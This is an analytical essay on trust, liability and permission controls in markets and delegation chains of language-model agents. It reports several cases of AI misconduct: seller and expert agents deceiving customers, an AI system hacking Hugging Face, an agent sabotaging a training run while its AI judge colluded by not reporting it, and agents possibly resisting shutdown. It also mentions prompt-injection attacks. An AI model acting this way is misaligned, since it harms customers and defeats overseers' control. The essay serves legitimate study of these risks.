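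*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for markets in which language-model agents sell services to one another. It lists three weaknesses of such markets: fraud is cheap, customers find it hard to judge the quality of a service, and an agent's output varies from one request to the next. In the proposed system, the customer's own model checks whether a reply is a valid answer to its request. The system also measures how far an agent's behaviour has drifted, allowing for its normal variation, so that one odd answer counts for less than a lasting change. The aim is evolutionary stability, a term from biology which here means that a few cheats entering an honest market would earn less than the other agents and so wouldn't spread.

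The drift measure could detect the agent that cheated after 18 honest jobs, but only after it cheated. The validity check works only if the customer's model can recognise good work. The check might reject a test report about the wrong website, but it couldn't show whether the tester had tried two browsers or twenty.

### Quality that the buyer can't see

George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose a thorough test is worth 12 to a customer and costs the tester 9, while a superficial one is worth 4 and costs 2. If half of all tests are thorough and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most 8, the average value of a test. Thorough testers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Customers then realise that only superficial tests are left and pay at most 4. The market loses the gain of 3 that each thorough test would have created.

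Akerlof's best-known example is the used car, whose faults the buyer discovers after driving it. Reputation can help with goods like these because the buyer eventually learns their quality and can report it. The buyer of a **credence good** can't fully judge its quality even after using it. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether a cheaper treatment would have worked, and a driver can't tell whether the mechanic replaced a part. Much of what AI agents sell to one another probably consists of credence goods, including the tests in the booking example.

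### GPT-5.1 in a market for expert services

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a credence-goods market in which four experts competed for four customers, all played by GPT-5.1. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and wasn't told which. A thorough treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only a small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

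The experts posted a price for each treatment, learned what was wrong with each customer, and decided what to do and what to charge. They could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the thorough treatment for a small problem (over-treatment), or charging for the thorough treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). Erlei and Meub varied three rules:

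- Under verifiability, the customer could see which treatment it received, so the expert had to charge the matching price.
- Under liability, the expert had to solve the problem.
- Under reputation, customers could recognise an expert they had met before, but they saw only their own history with it.

They also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts had no stated goal, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the joint payoff. Experts competed for customers in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how much competition contributed.

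In theory, verifiability lets customers infer an expert's honesty from its prices. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 to provide and the thorough one costs 6. If it charges 3 and 7, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. If it charges 4 and 7, it earns more from the cheap treatment, and customers should expect to receive that one whatever their problem is.

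Erlei and Meub first ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and goal. Without liability or verifiability, customers approached experts only when the experts were maximising the joint payoff. Those experts set very low prices and lost money. Under verifiability, every customer entered when experts had no stated goal, at average prices of 4 and 7. This was a mistake, because a customer that always receives the cheap treatment for 4 gains 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying out. No customer entered when experts maximised their own payoff, although the experts' average prices of 5 and 9 gave them no reason to cheat. Staying out was sensible, because these experts planned to cheat anyway and the cheap treatment at a price of 5 gains a customer nothing on average, but Erlei and Meub count it as a departure from theory.

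Liability brought every customer into the market, whatever the experts' goal. Customers gained little when experts had no goal or maximised their own payoff, because those experts charged 8 for either treatment, although theory predicts that competition would push the price down to 5. Liability in this experiment meant that the software prevented experts from under-treating, which is stronger than a threat of damages. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would treat customers properly for fear of having to compensate them.

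### What happened over sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each condition, leaving out liability. Prices fell over the first few rounds, and most customers entered. The table shows how often experts under-treated customers with big problems. The first row comes from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), who used almost the same setup with people.

| Experts | No added rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
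|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% |

With both rules in place, people under-treated about half as often as with neither. The rules hardly changed GPT-5.1's behavior, but when its instructions told it to care about the customer, it rarely under-treated under any rules. Reputation had its largest effect on experts with no stated goal, which under-treated 13 percentage points less often, but the share of customers they overcharged rose from 61.5% to 100%.

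Reputation could have worked because a customer whose problem remained unsolved could deduce that the expert had under-treated it and avoid that expert in the next round. Erlei and Meub found that customers instead chose experts whose prices were low enough. Each active expert typically had about three customers, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets. A dissatisfied customer therefore posed little threat to an expert.

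Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation and verifiability sometimes made agents poorer. When experts maximised their own payoff, reputation cut the four customers' total income over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have received by staying out of the market. Most of this loss came from a less favourable mix of problems among the customers who traded, not from a change in the experts' behaviour. With and without reputation, the experts charged similar prices and under-treated every big problem, so only customers with small problems had them solved. The reported incomes imply that about 69% of the customers who traded without reputation had small problems, compared with about 47% of those who traded with it.

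The same difficulty affects the result for verifiability. When experts had no stated goal, verifiability lowered the market's total income from 14.6 to 8.0 per round, but the share of trading customers with small problems also fell, from about 63% to 40%. If half the trading customers had small problems in both cases, total income would have been about 10.7 without verifiability and 11.9 with it. The evidence that these rules failed to make GPT-5.1 honest is much stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

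### Warrants in a simulated shop

A seller can also back its claims with money. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online shop in which GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs the seller $4, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the prices, but sellers can advertise a low-quality product as high-quality and sell it for $8. The seller then makes a $6 profit, compared with $4 on an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer loses $4.

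In one version of the market, buyers can only rate sellers. In the other, a seller can also back its claim with a "warrant" by staking $8 on it. A buyer that finds the claim false can pay $1 to challenge it and receive the $8. If a buyer challenges a false claim with probability *p*, lying earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honesty when *p* is above one quarter. Buyers learn the true quality after the purchase, so a challenge to a false claim always succeeds and gains them $7. A shop owner who never finds out how thoroughly an agent tested her page couldn't use a warrant like this.

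The table gives averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell by more than two thirds, but probably not because buyers punished the sellers. Sellers in the version with warrants earned $84 from 14 deceptive sales, the full $6 on each, so by these figures no seller lost its stake. Either those sellers didn't attach warrants to their false claims, or buyers didn't challenge them. The rule may still have deterred other sellers, or they may have responded directly to its description in their instructions, which mentions honest advertising and penalties.

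The comparison also provides little evidence about ratings. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer in every run, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller interested only in profit would therefore lie every time. Yet in the version with only ratings, GPT-4o lied in about 13% of sales.

That rate was also unstable. In another set of runs with ratings only, sellers offered an average of 131.6 deceptive products instead of 45.8. In further tests, Lei and colleagues let sellers communicate and opened the discussion with a message about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With ratings only, deceptive sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8, although the researchers had expected this pressure to encourage cheating. Adding warrants reduced them to zero under higher fees and to 1.0 under debt, but only from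 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war, a difference well within the variation between runs. The number of deceptive products therefore varied more between tests without warrants than between the two versions in the main comparison.

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers each round about five ways to exploit a reputation system. The table shows how often the sellers chose the dishonest answer.

| Weakness | Share choosing to exploit it |
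|---|---|
| Cheating in the last round | 100% |
| Returning under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Cheating before buyers have any ratings to go by | 43.4% |
| Building a reputation cheaply in order to exploit it later | 23.2% |
| Cheating before new ratings become visible | 16.2% |

These are answers to multiple-choice questions, not observed behaviour. The question about cheap reputations was whether sellers would lower their prices, which the market didn't allow. The question about new identities described sellers as having many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not they did. However, sellers did use the option to return with a clean record, about 10.6 times per run. They had no financial reason to do so, since bad ratings cost them nothing.

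### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

A warrant requires someone to establish whether a claim was false. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) studies a platform that can't do this and sees only customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. The sellers are language models that write product listings and may invent features, such as "organic" or "clinically tested". Under competitive pressure, four models invented 63–80% of the features they added to their listings, despite instructions to be honest.

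The platform lowers a seller's reputation when customers complain. Let *D* be the share of customers who complain and *r* the seller's reputation, between 0 and 1. The penalty in each round is

*c* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × (*D* − 0.075),

or zero if *D* is below 0.075, where *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance of 0.075 protects honest sellers from the occasional mistaken complaint. The penalty rises with reputation because Yang and colleagues assume that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so that each complaint about them stands for more deception. If 17.5% of customers complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c* and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c*.

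In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the beta score and 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint. The rule also gave the best result for all four models when Yang and colleagues added the harm to customers and the honest sellers' losses.

To set the allowance, the platform has to know how many complaints an honest seller receives. Yang and colleagues propose estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group. Their results suggest that they may not be the largest group in a competitive market of language models. The rule also depends on complaints coming from real customers. If false identities are as cheap as they are in ERC-8004, a competitor could spend a few dollars on false complaints and push an honest seller above the allowance.

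The penalty did little to change what sellers wrote. Yang and colleagues compared sellers under four conditions:

1. Lying carried no penalty, and sellers received no extra text.
2. Lying carried no penalty, and sellers sometimes received a general note asking them to reflect.
3. Lying carried a penalty, and sellers received the same general note.
4. Lying carried a penalty, and after each fall in reputation sellers received a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have lowered them.

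Adding the penalty to the general note had almost no effect on fabrication. Replacing the general note with the specific one greatly reduced it, at least when the system kept the lesson in the seller's memory. Fabrication was lower than among sellers that received the general note and no penalty by 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two open models, and by 17 points in GPT-4.1 mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

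Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the sellers became honest once lying lost them sales. However, none of the four conditions gave sellers the specific note without a penalty, so the design can't separate a response to lost sales from a response to the note. Yang and colleagues also report that a version of the note that appeared every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty, which suggests that the wording matters a lot. In a real market, the seller's owner writes the seller's prompt, so a platform can lower the seller's rating but may not be able to add a note explaining what to learn from the lower rating.

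The sellers were also poor at deliberate cheating. A seller that calculated perfectly could invent just enough features to stay below the allowance, misleading about 2.3% of customers. When Yang and colleagues told the models to do this, they lied far too much, damaged their reputations and misled 24–35% of customers.

### Which rules changed what agents did

Agents in these markets mostly ignored rules that put their future income at risk. GPT-5.1 kept under-treating customers that could have left, and the four models in Yang and colleagues' simulation kept making up features as their sales fell. Yet in Malenfant's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol responded almost perfectly to a cost of a few hundredths of a point. The experiments differed both in the models they used and in how those models learned about the cost. Malenfant's prompt stated it before the decision, while a seller that is losing its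 reputation has to connect a fall in sales with something it wrote earlier. Yang and colleagues' specific note pointed the seller towards that connection.

Liability worked for GPT-5.1 under every goal because it made under-treatment impossible. GPT-4o, instructed to maximise its profit, deceived less when warrants were in place, but it isn't clear that the threat of losing the stake was the reason. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, which also found that warrants reduced cheating by language-model sellers when the buyers were people. Reputation and verifiability reduced under-treatment among people but barely affected GPT-5.1 when it had no instruction to consider the customer.

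For GPT-5.1, the stated goal mattered far more than reputation or verifiability, but a marketplace doesn't choose its sellers' goals. Without an added rule, experts told to be fair roughly broke even, while those told to maximise their own payoff earned 1.31 per round, so a company had good reason to choose the selfish instruction. Under verifiability, the fair experts earned 0.85 and the selfish ones 0.54. A company might then choose fairness, but all four experts in each market had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fair expert could survive among selfish rivals.

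## Who answers when a chain of delegation causes harm

A penalty makes agents more careful only if it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm, and in a chain several parties may fit that description. Suppose the shop owner's agent, which runs on software from company X, hires company Y's coding agent to build the booking page. It gives Y's agent the password to the shop's whole customer database, although the page needs only the appointment calendar. Y's agent hires company Z's testing agent and sends it a copy of the customer list to make the test realistic. Z's agent normally tests with invented customers, so it posts its report at a public web address, with screenshots that show the names and phone numbers of 2,000 real people.

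Each of these decisions would have been harmless if the other parties had acted differently. Y's agent could have kept the list to itself, and Z's public report would have been fine if the customers in it had been invented, as they usually were.

### Cause, accountability and liability

All three companies' agents helped cause the leak, because it wouldn't have happened if any one of them had acted differently. The shop owner also helped cause it by using X's software. Many parties in a chain of delegation can easily help cause the same harm, so identifying them doesn't settle who has to answer for it.

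Accountability needs an identified party. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, when X delegates a task to Y and Y passes part of it to Z, Y still answers to X for that part. They warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because nobody can reasonably expect a human user to audit a delegate several steps away.

Liability is a duty to pay, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, such as Y's insurer, which may owe the whole sum. Z might explain its mistake fully and lose Y as a customer but owe nothing, because its contract with Y excludes damages.

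### Why sharing the loss can leave nobody careful

Before Z's report went online, someone could have checked it for real people's details. Suppose this check costs 4 and would prevent an expected loss of 9, and all three companies know a court will divide any loss equally. A company that pays for the check spends 4 but saves only 3, its share of the loss. So none of them pays for it, although the check would leave the three better off by 5 in total.

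The companies could agree in advance to split the cost. But agents that meet for a single job may never negotiate such an agreement, and X may not know that Z is involved.

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that when several parties contribute to one result and nobody can observe their individual efforts, dividing the whole result among them, in equal or unequal shares, generally can't give all of them a reason to do what is best for the group. Suppose companies X, Y and Z are responsible for checking the permissions, the shared data and the published report, respectively. Each check costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of 9. A company gains from its check only if it bears more than four ninths of the loss, and three companies can't all bear that much.

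Holmström solves this by bringing in an outsider, so that the payments no longer have to add up to the loss. If each company had to pay the full loss, each would save 9 by spending 4. The victims shouldn't receive all three payments, because they would profit from a leak. A regulator could keep the excess as a fine.

A simpler option is a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. If Y and Z make their checks and X doesn't, X alone pays, so X is better off spending 4 on its check than facing an expected loss of 9. This works only if the court can find out what each agent checked, and the agents' logs may be the only evidence.

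### When the party responsible can't pay

Even a well-designed rule has little effect on a company with few assets. Suppose Z could spend 3 to cut the chance of a harm of 100 from 10% to 2%. The expected harm would fall from 10 to 2, so the precaution is worthwhile. But if Z has only 5 in assets, it can't lose more than 5, however much harm it does. Its expected loss without the precaution is 10% of 5, or 0.5, so it won't spend 3 to avoid that.

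Steven Shavell analysed this **judgment-proof problem** in 1986. It is so called because a court's judgment can't extract money that a defendant doesn't have. Z would need assets of about 37 before the precaution paid for itself. A company that couldn't cover the whole harm can therefore still have enough to lose to make the precaution worthwhile, but a very small company doesn't. A very small company also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that it would never have to pay.

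AI agents make this situation easy to create. One person can rent access to a model and sell a testing service without owning anything else. A larger company could place its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with almost no assets.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. If Z had to insure the full harm of 100, an insurer that could observe the precaution would charge a premium of about 2 if Z took it and 10 if Z didn't. Spending 3 on the precaution would then save Z about 8 in premiums. Z couldn't pay a premium of 10 from assets of 5, so it would have to take the precaution, raise its prices or close.

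Another option is to make a richer company answer for a poorer one. Suppose X has to pay the victims 100, and each company can then claim from the one it hired. If Y has 40 and Z has 5, Z pays Y 5, Y pays X 45, and X bears the remaining 55. X therefore has a strong reason to ask how much Y is worth and whom Y's agent is likely to hire.

### An agent with nothing to lose

These remedies all act on companies, although programs made the decisions that led to the leak. DeBardeleben argued in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (August 2026) that this leaves a gap. In one example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could make it finish by loosening an error tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, which would hide a real fault. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows before she acts that her colleagues may find out and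 that her career could suffer, and this influences her decision.

An AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison can't deter it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down after an incident. DeBardeleben regards this as engineering feedback, which changes the system but doesn't threaten it beforehand. He calls this difference between people and AI systems **accountability asymmetry**.

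One reply is that nobody tries to punish an autopilot or a medical device, and that courts and regulators instead deal with the companies that make and use them. DeBardeleben accepts much of this. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, and carried out about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but DeBardeleben points out that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had made it less likely to refuse and had relied on containment that failed. He still objects that a penalty for the company comes after the harm, so it can prevent an action only if fear of the penalty has already led the company to control what the agent can do.

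The reply therefore succeeds when the company has enough to lose, finds out what its agents do and can change them in time. Z fails the first condition because its assets are just 5.

DeBardeleben's argument is also weaker as a claim about behaviour than as a claim about punishment, because an agent can respond to a cost without having a stake of its own, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Malenfant's experiment. Y could tell its agent what a leak would cost the company, and the agent might weigh that before sharing a customer list. DeBardeleben's distinction between predicting a consequence and bearing it still matters, because this deterrent works only if Y writes it into the instructions, whereas a human employee fears dismissal even if the boss never mentions it.

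Giving agents a real stake in their own survival could make matters worse. DeBardeleben warns that such agents might resist being shut down or hide their defects to keep their authority.

He proposes instead that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. Y's coding agent could ask to send out the customer list, but a separate system with access to the shop's privacy rules would decide. But a second model isn't automatically an independent check. In an Anthropic simulation that DeBardeleben cites, an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing its record declined to report it because the judge shared the objection.

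### The three companies in court

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for a principal and under the principal's control. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument and not as an agent. The article adds that a uniform act, adopted by nearly every US state, allows a program to bind its user to a contract that no human has reviewed. The agreements between the agents in the booking chain are therefore probably valid contracts between the people or companies behind them.

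It is less clear who those people are. The shop owner was using X's software when it hired Y. If the software was her tool, then she hired Y, and X may only have sold her a product. If X instead undertook to get the page built on her behalf, X is her agent in the legal sense, and Y may be a **subagent**, someone an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. If Y is a subagent, X has to answer to her for what Y does, because an agent is responsible to the principal for the subagents it appoints.

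Y and Z might not be subagents either. Each decides how to do the work, so it looks more like an independent contractor, and American law doesn't usually hold a customer liable for its contractor's mistakes. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that it is also hard to apply *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in their work, because the chain of authorisation breaks when agents cross from one company to another without a human decision. But the rule can cover acts that an employer never authorised, so the bigger obstacle for the victims is probably that Y and Z aren't employees of anyone else in the chain.

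The companies can't easily blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Dickinson Wright cites, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. But that case involved only one company, so it doesn't show how to choose among three.

The victims might also be able to sue under product liability law. Dickinson Wright notes that in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed. The supplier of a sound part is usually not liable just because somebody combined it badly with other parts, so Z could argue that its tester worked as designed and that Y supplied the wrong data. As Srinivasan points out, this rule assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. No person chose the combination of X's, Y's and Z's agents, so a court would have to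 decide whether X had "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

**Joint liability** would let the victims sue all three companies together. Suppose they have lost 90 and a court finds the companies equally at fault. If each company owes only its own share, the victims receive 65: 30 from X, 30 from Y and 5 from Z, which has no more money. If the companies are jointly and severally liable, the victims can collect the whole 90 from whichever companies can pay, and X and Y have to cover what Z can't. The victims must still show that each company contributed to the harm. Srinivasan thinks this would be nearly impossible in most current systems, because nobody records the instructions and data that pass between agents.

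California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. She objects that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses this defence, but the wording seems to cover all three companies here, and perhaps the shop owner as well. The law does lack a rule for dividing the loss among them once the defence is gone. It also doesn't appear to stop Y from arguing that the harm came from Z's choices.

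The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. X, Y and Z are each the provider of their own agent, and the shop owner is a deployer of X's. Y may also be a deployer of Z's agent, though nobody at Y chose it. Srinivasan warns that responsibility is spread across these roles, and that a deployer may not know which agents worked for it further down the chain. The Act is mainly a safety regulation and doesn't set out how companies should share compensation. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, and a booking page probably isn't one.

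Srinivasan wants legislators to require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and to say who pays when agents from different companies together cause harm. One option she offers is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. If X bore the expected loss of 9 under this presumption, it would gain by spending 4 on the check or by paying Y to do it. The presumption would be less helpful if X's agent had only hired Y's agent and Y's agent had done all the orchestrating, because the two companies would argue about which of them was presumed responsible.

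### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced a bill to make companies liable when AI agents hack computers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

- An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if it knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
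- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting such offences.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill. It had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. Its prospects are uncertain. *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* (MeriTalk) notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and that many of Hawley's fellow Republicans are more concerned with competition from China.

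The bill is meant to close a gap in existing law. Dickinson Wright explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is already suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law, so a court may decide how far existing law extends before Congress acts.

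At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley compared AI agents to ordinary products, saying that the makers of a faulty product have to pay for the harm it does. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), which reports the remark, describes him as pushing for strict liability, under which developers would pay even if they were not at fault. The bill as MeriTalk describes it is milder, because a developer that has taken reasonable safeguards would have a defence.

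It also wouldn't cover the leak of the customer list. Y's agent had a valid password, and Z's agent posted a report it was free to post, so nobody hacked anything. Suppose instead that Z's agent had broken into another company's server to find realistic test data. Z would be the operator, and the developer of Z's agent might be liable too. X and Y didn't run the agent and may not have known it existed, so a knowledge requirement would probably protect them. A company could then reduce its risk by staying ignorant of whom its agents hire, unless the law also made it responsible for finding out.

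A separate proposal, Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, would require agents to act in a user's best interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The draft, which he released for comment, would also create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The duty to users could help the shop owner against X, whose agent gave away a password that Y didn't need. It would help her less against Y and Z, whose agents weren't working for her in the same sense, and it might not help her customers, who weren't X's users.

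### Contracts that shift the loss

Legislators are discussing moving liability towards developers, but providers can use their contracts to move it to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI companies has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A contract of this kind usually binds only the parties that signed it. The 2,000 customers whose details are online never accepted X's terms, so they could still sue X. But if the shop owner tried to recover her own losses from X, X could use the terms as a defence. If the terms also require her to reimburse X, she might have to repay what X paid her customers.

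If all three companies use similar terms, the loss may end up with the shop owner, who knew the least about the chain. It would then be up to her to pay 4 for the check. She would do so to avoid an expected loss of 9, but only if she knew that Z existed and what its agent did with its reports. If her shop is worth less than the harm, passing the loss to her also brings back the judgment-proof problem.

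Shifting liability by contract isn't always harmful. If the shop owner insists on giving X's agent access to everything, against X's advice, she can prevent the leak most easily. The terms do harm when they place the loss on someone who can't prevent it, which is likely when the same standard form covers every customer.

### Permissions that narrow at each handoff

A system that enforces limits on agents can prevent some harms before anyone has to go to court. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues describe tokens that carry a delegator's permission along with restrictions, such as read-only access to one folder. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions before passing a token on, but can't remove any.

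*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically. A delegate's permissions are the overlap between what its delegator was allowed to do and what the delegate's own role allows. If X's agent may use the calendar and the customer list, and it delegates to Y's coding agent, whose role covers the calendar and the website, then Y's agent may use only the calendar. Prohibitions accumulate, so a delegate inherits every ban that applied to its delegator, plus any new ones.

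Budgets need more care than permissions, because spending accumulates. Suppose the shop owner gives X's agent a limit of 100. After spending 30, X's agent hires Y's and lowers the limit to 80. Y's agent spends 20, then hires Z's and lowers the limit to 60. Under Muruaga's rule, each delegate inherits both the limit and the chain's total spending so far.

| Agent | Limit | Already spent by the chain | Most it can spend |
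|---|---|---|---|
| X's agent | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Y's agent | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Z's agent | 60 | 50 | 10 |

If an attacker takes over Z's agent, it can spend at most 10, and the whole chain can never spend more than 100. If the three limits were separate allowances, the attacker could spend 60 through Z's agent, and the three agents together could spend 240. The delegates also have to share one record of spending. If X's agent hired two coding agents at once and each kept its own records, both could spend the same 50.

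Muruaga proves that the damage a delegate can do never increases from one handoff to the next. The proof assumes that infrastructure outside the language models calculates the limits and that attackers can't tamper with it.

Permissions alone would not have stopped the leak if Y's agent needed the customer list. Y's agent could be allowed to read customer data and Z's agent to publish reports, and the harm came from combining the two. Muruaga therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations, which the system checks against everything the chain has done so far. If the list included reading customer data and publishing to the web, the system would block Z's agent from posting its report. But someone would have to think of that combination in advance, and X, Y and Z would all have to run their agents under the same system. Muruaga designed it for a single enterprise with shared controls, which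 three unrelated parties may not have.

Muruaga's tests assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests, the protection cut the success rate of attempts to steal data from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. Attempts to manipulate something, such as a record, still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. The protection also lowered the agents' usefulness on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

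### Signed records and what they prove

When prevention fails, an investigator needs to reconstruct the chain of delegation. *Overlaying Governance* argues that an agent should therefore act under its own name instead of impersonating its user. If Y's agent logs in as the shop owner and copies the customer list, the database records that she copied it herself.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of its behavior, a cryptographic key and a signed link to a responsible human. The link is meant to stop an owner from denying responsibility for an agent, and the fingerprint and profile are meant to expose an owner who secretly swaps the model. An identified owner may still be unable to pay, so identity solves only part of the problem Z presents.

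Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, try to establish after an incident which company released an output and whether the company above it in the chain authorised the handoff. Each company's system signs a hash of everything its agent releases, so that the output can be traced to that company. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The agent never holds the signing key, so an attacker who deceives the agent can't make it sign false records.

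For the second question, Liu and Yu compare three ways of recording handoffs. Two need only the delegate's signature, so a thief who stole Z's key could create a false record of Y hiring Z for a job Y had never heard of. The third requires both companies to sign, so the thief would need Y's key as well. In a test with working agents, all 30 tasks passed the check, and a forged claim signed with only the delegate's key failed. The records raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds, so the delay is not a serious objection.

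In the case of the leak, these records could prove that X's agent authorised Y's, that Y's authorised Z's, and that the report with the customers' names came from Z exactly as it appeared online. Y couldn't deny having hired Z, and Z couldn't claim that somebody else had added the names later. If Y's system also signed the message in which its agent handed over the list, the record would show whether Y's agent had warned Z's that the customers were real, which a court applying a negligence rule would need to know.

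The records wouldn't prove that the work was sound or that nobody had deceived an agent. Z's signature on a report is equally valid whether its agent tried two browsers or twenty. If a hidden instruction on a web page had led Y's agent to send the customer list, as in a confused-deputy attack, every signature in the chain would still be genuine. Liu and Yu acknowledge both limits. Their design also assumes that each company's system signs what its agent really released and that a trusted registry decides which companies may take part. Two companies that collude can sign a handoff that never happened, and so can anyone who steals both companies' keys.

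Muruaga's limits have a similar gap. They restrict what an agent may do, but can't ensure that it chooses well among the permitted actions. A coding agent with access to one page and a budget of 50 can still spend the whole 50 on a bad page.

### Liability firebreaks and verifiable contracts

Tomašev and colleagues combine records with a rule about who is liable. They propose **liability firebreaks**, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user against its delegates' failures, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email.

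Suppose there is a firebreak at the point where Y's agent hires Z's. If Y accepts liability, it bears the whole expected loss of 9, so it will spend 4 on the check that nobody bought when the companies shared the loss. This solves the team problem for everything below Y in the chain, but Y's promise is worth only as much as Y can pay. If Y has assets of 5, it may readily accept liability for a harm of 100 that it couldn't cover.

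If Y refuses, the shop owner receives a request to approve handing her customer list to a testing agent. She may notice the danger then. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that when requests come too often, people start approving them without reading. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no meaningful control and serves only to absorb blame. A shop owner who clicks "approve" forty times a day is close to that position, and her approvals would look like informed consent in the signed record.

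The proposed contracts deal with payment. Before starting work, a delegate deposits a stake with a program that also holds its fee. The program treats the work as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and deposits a matching sum. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The contract also protects the delegate, for example by compensating it if the delegator cancels the job.

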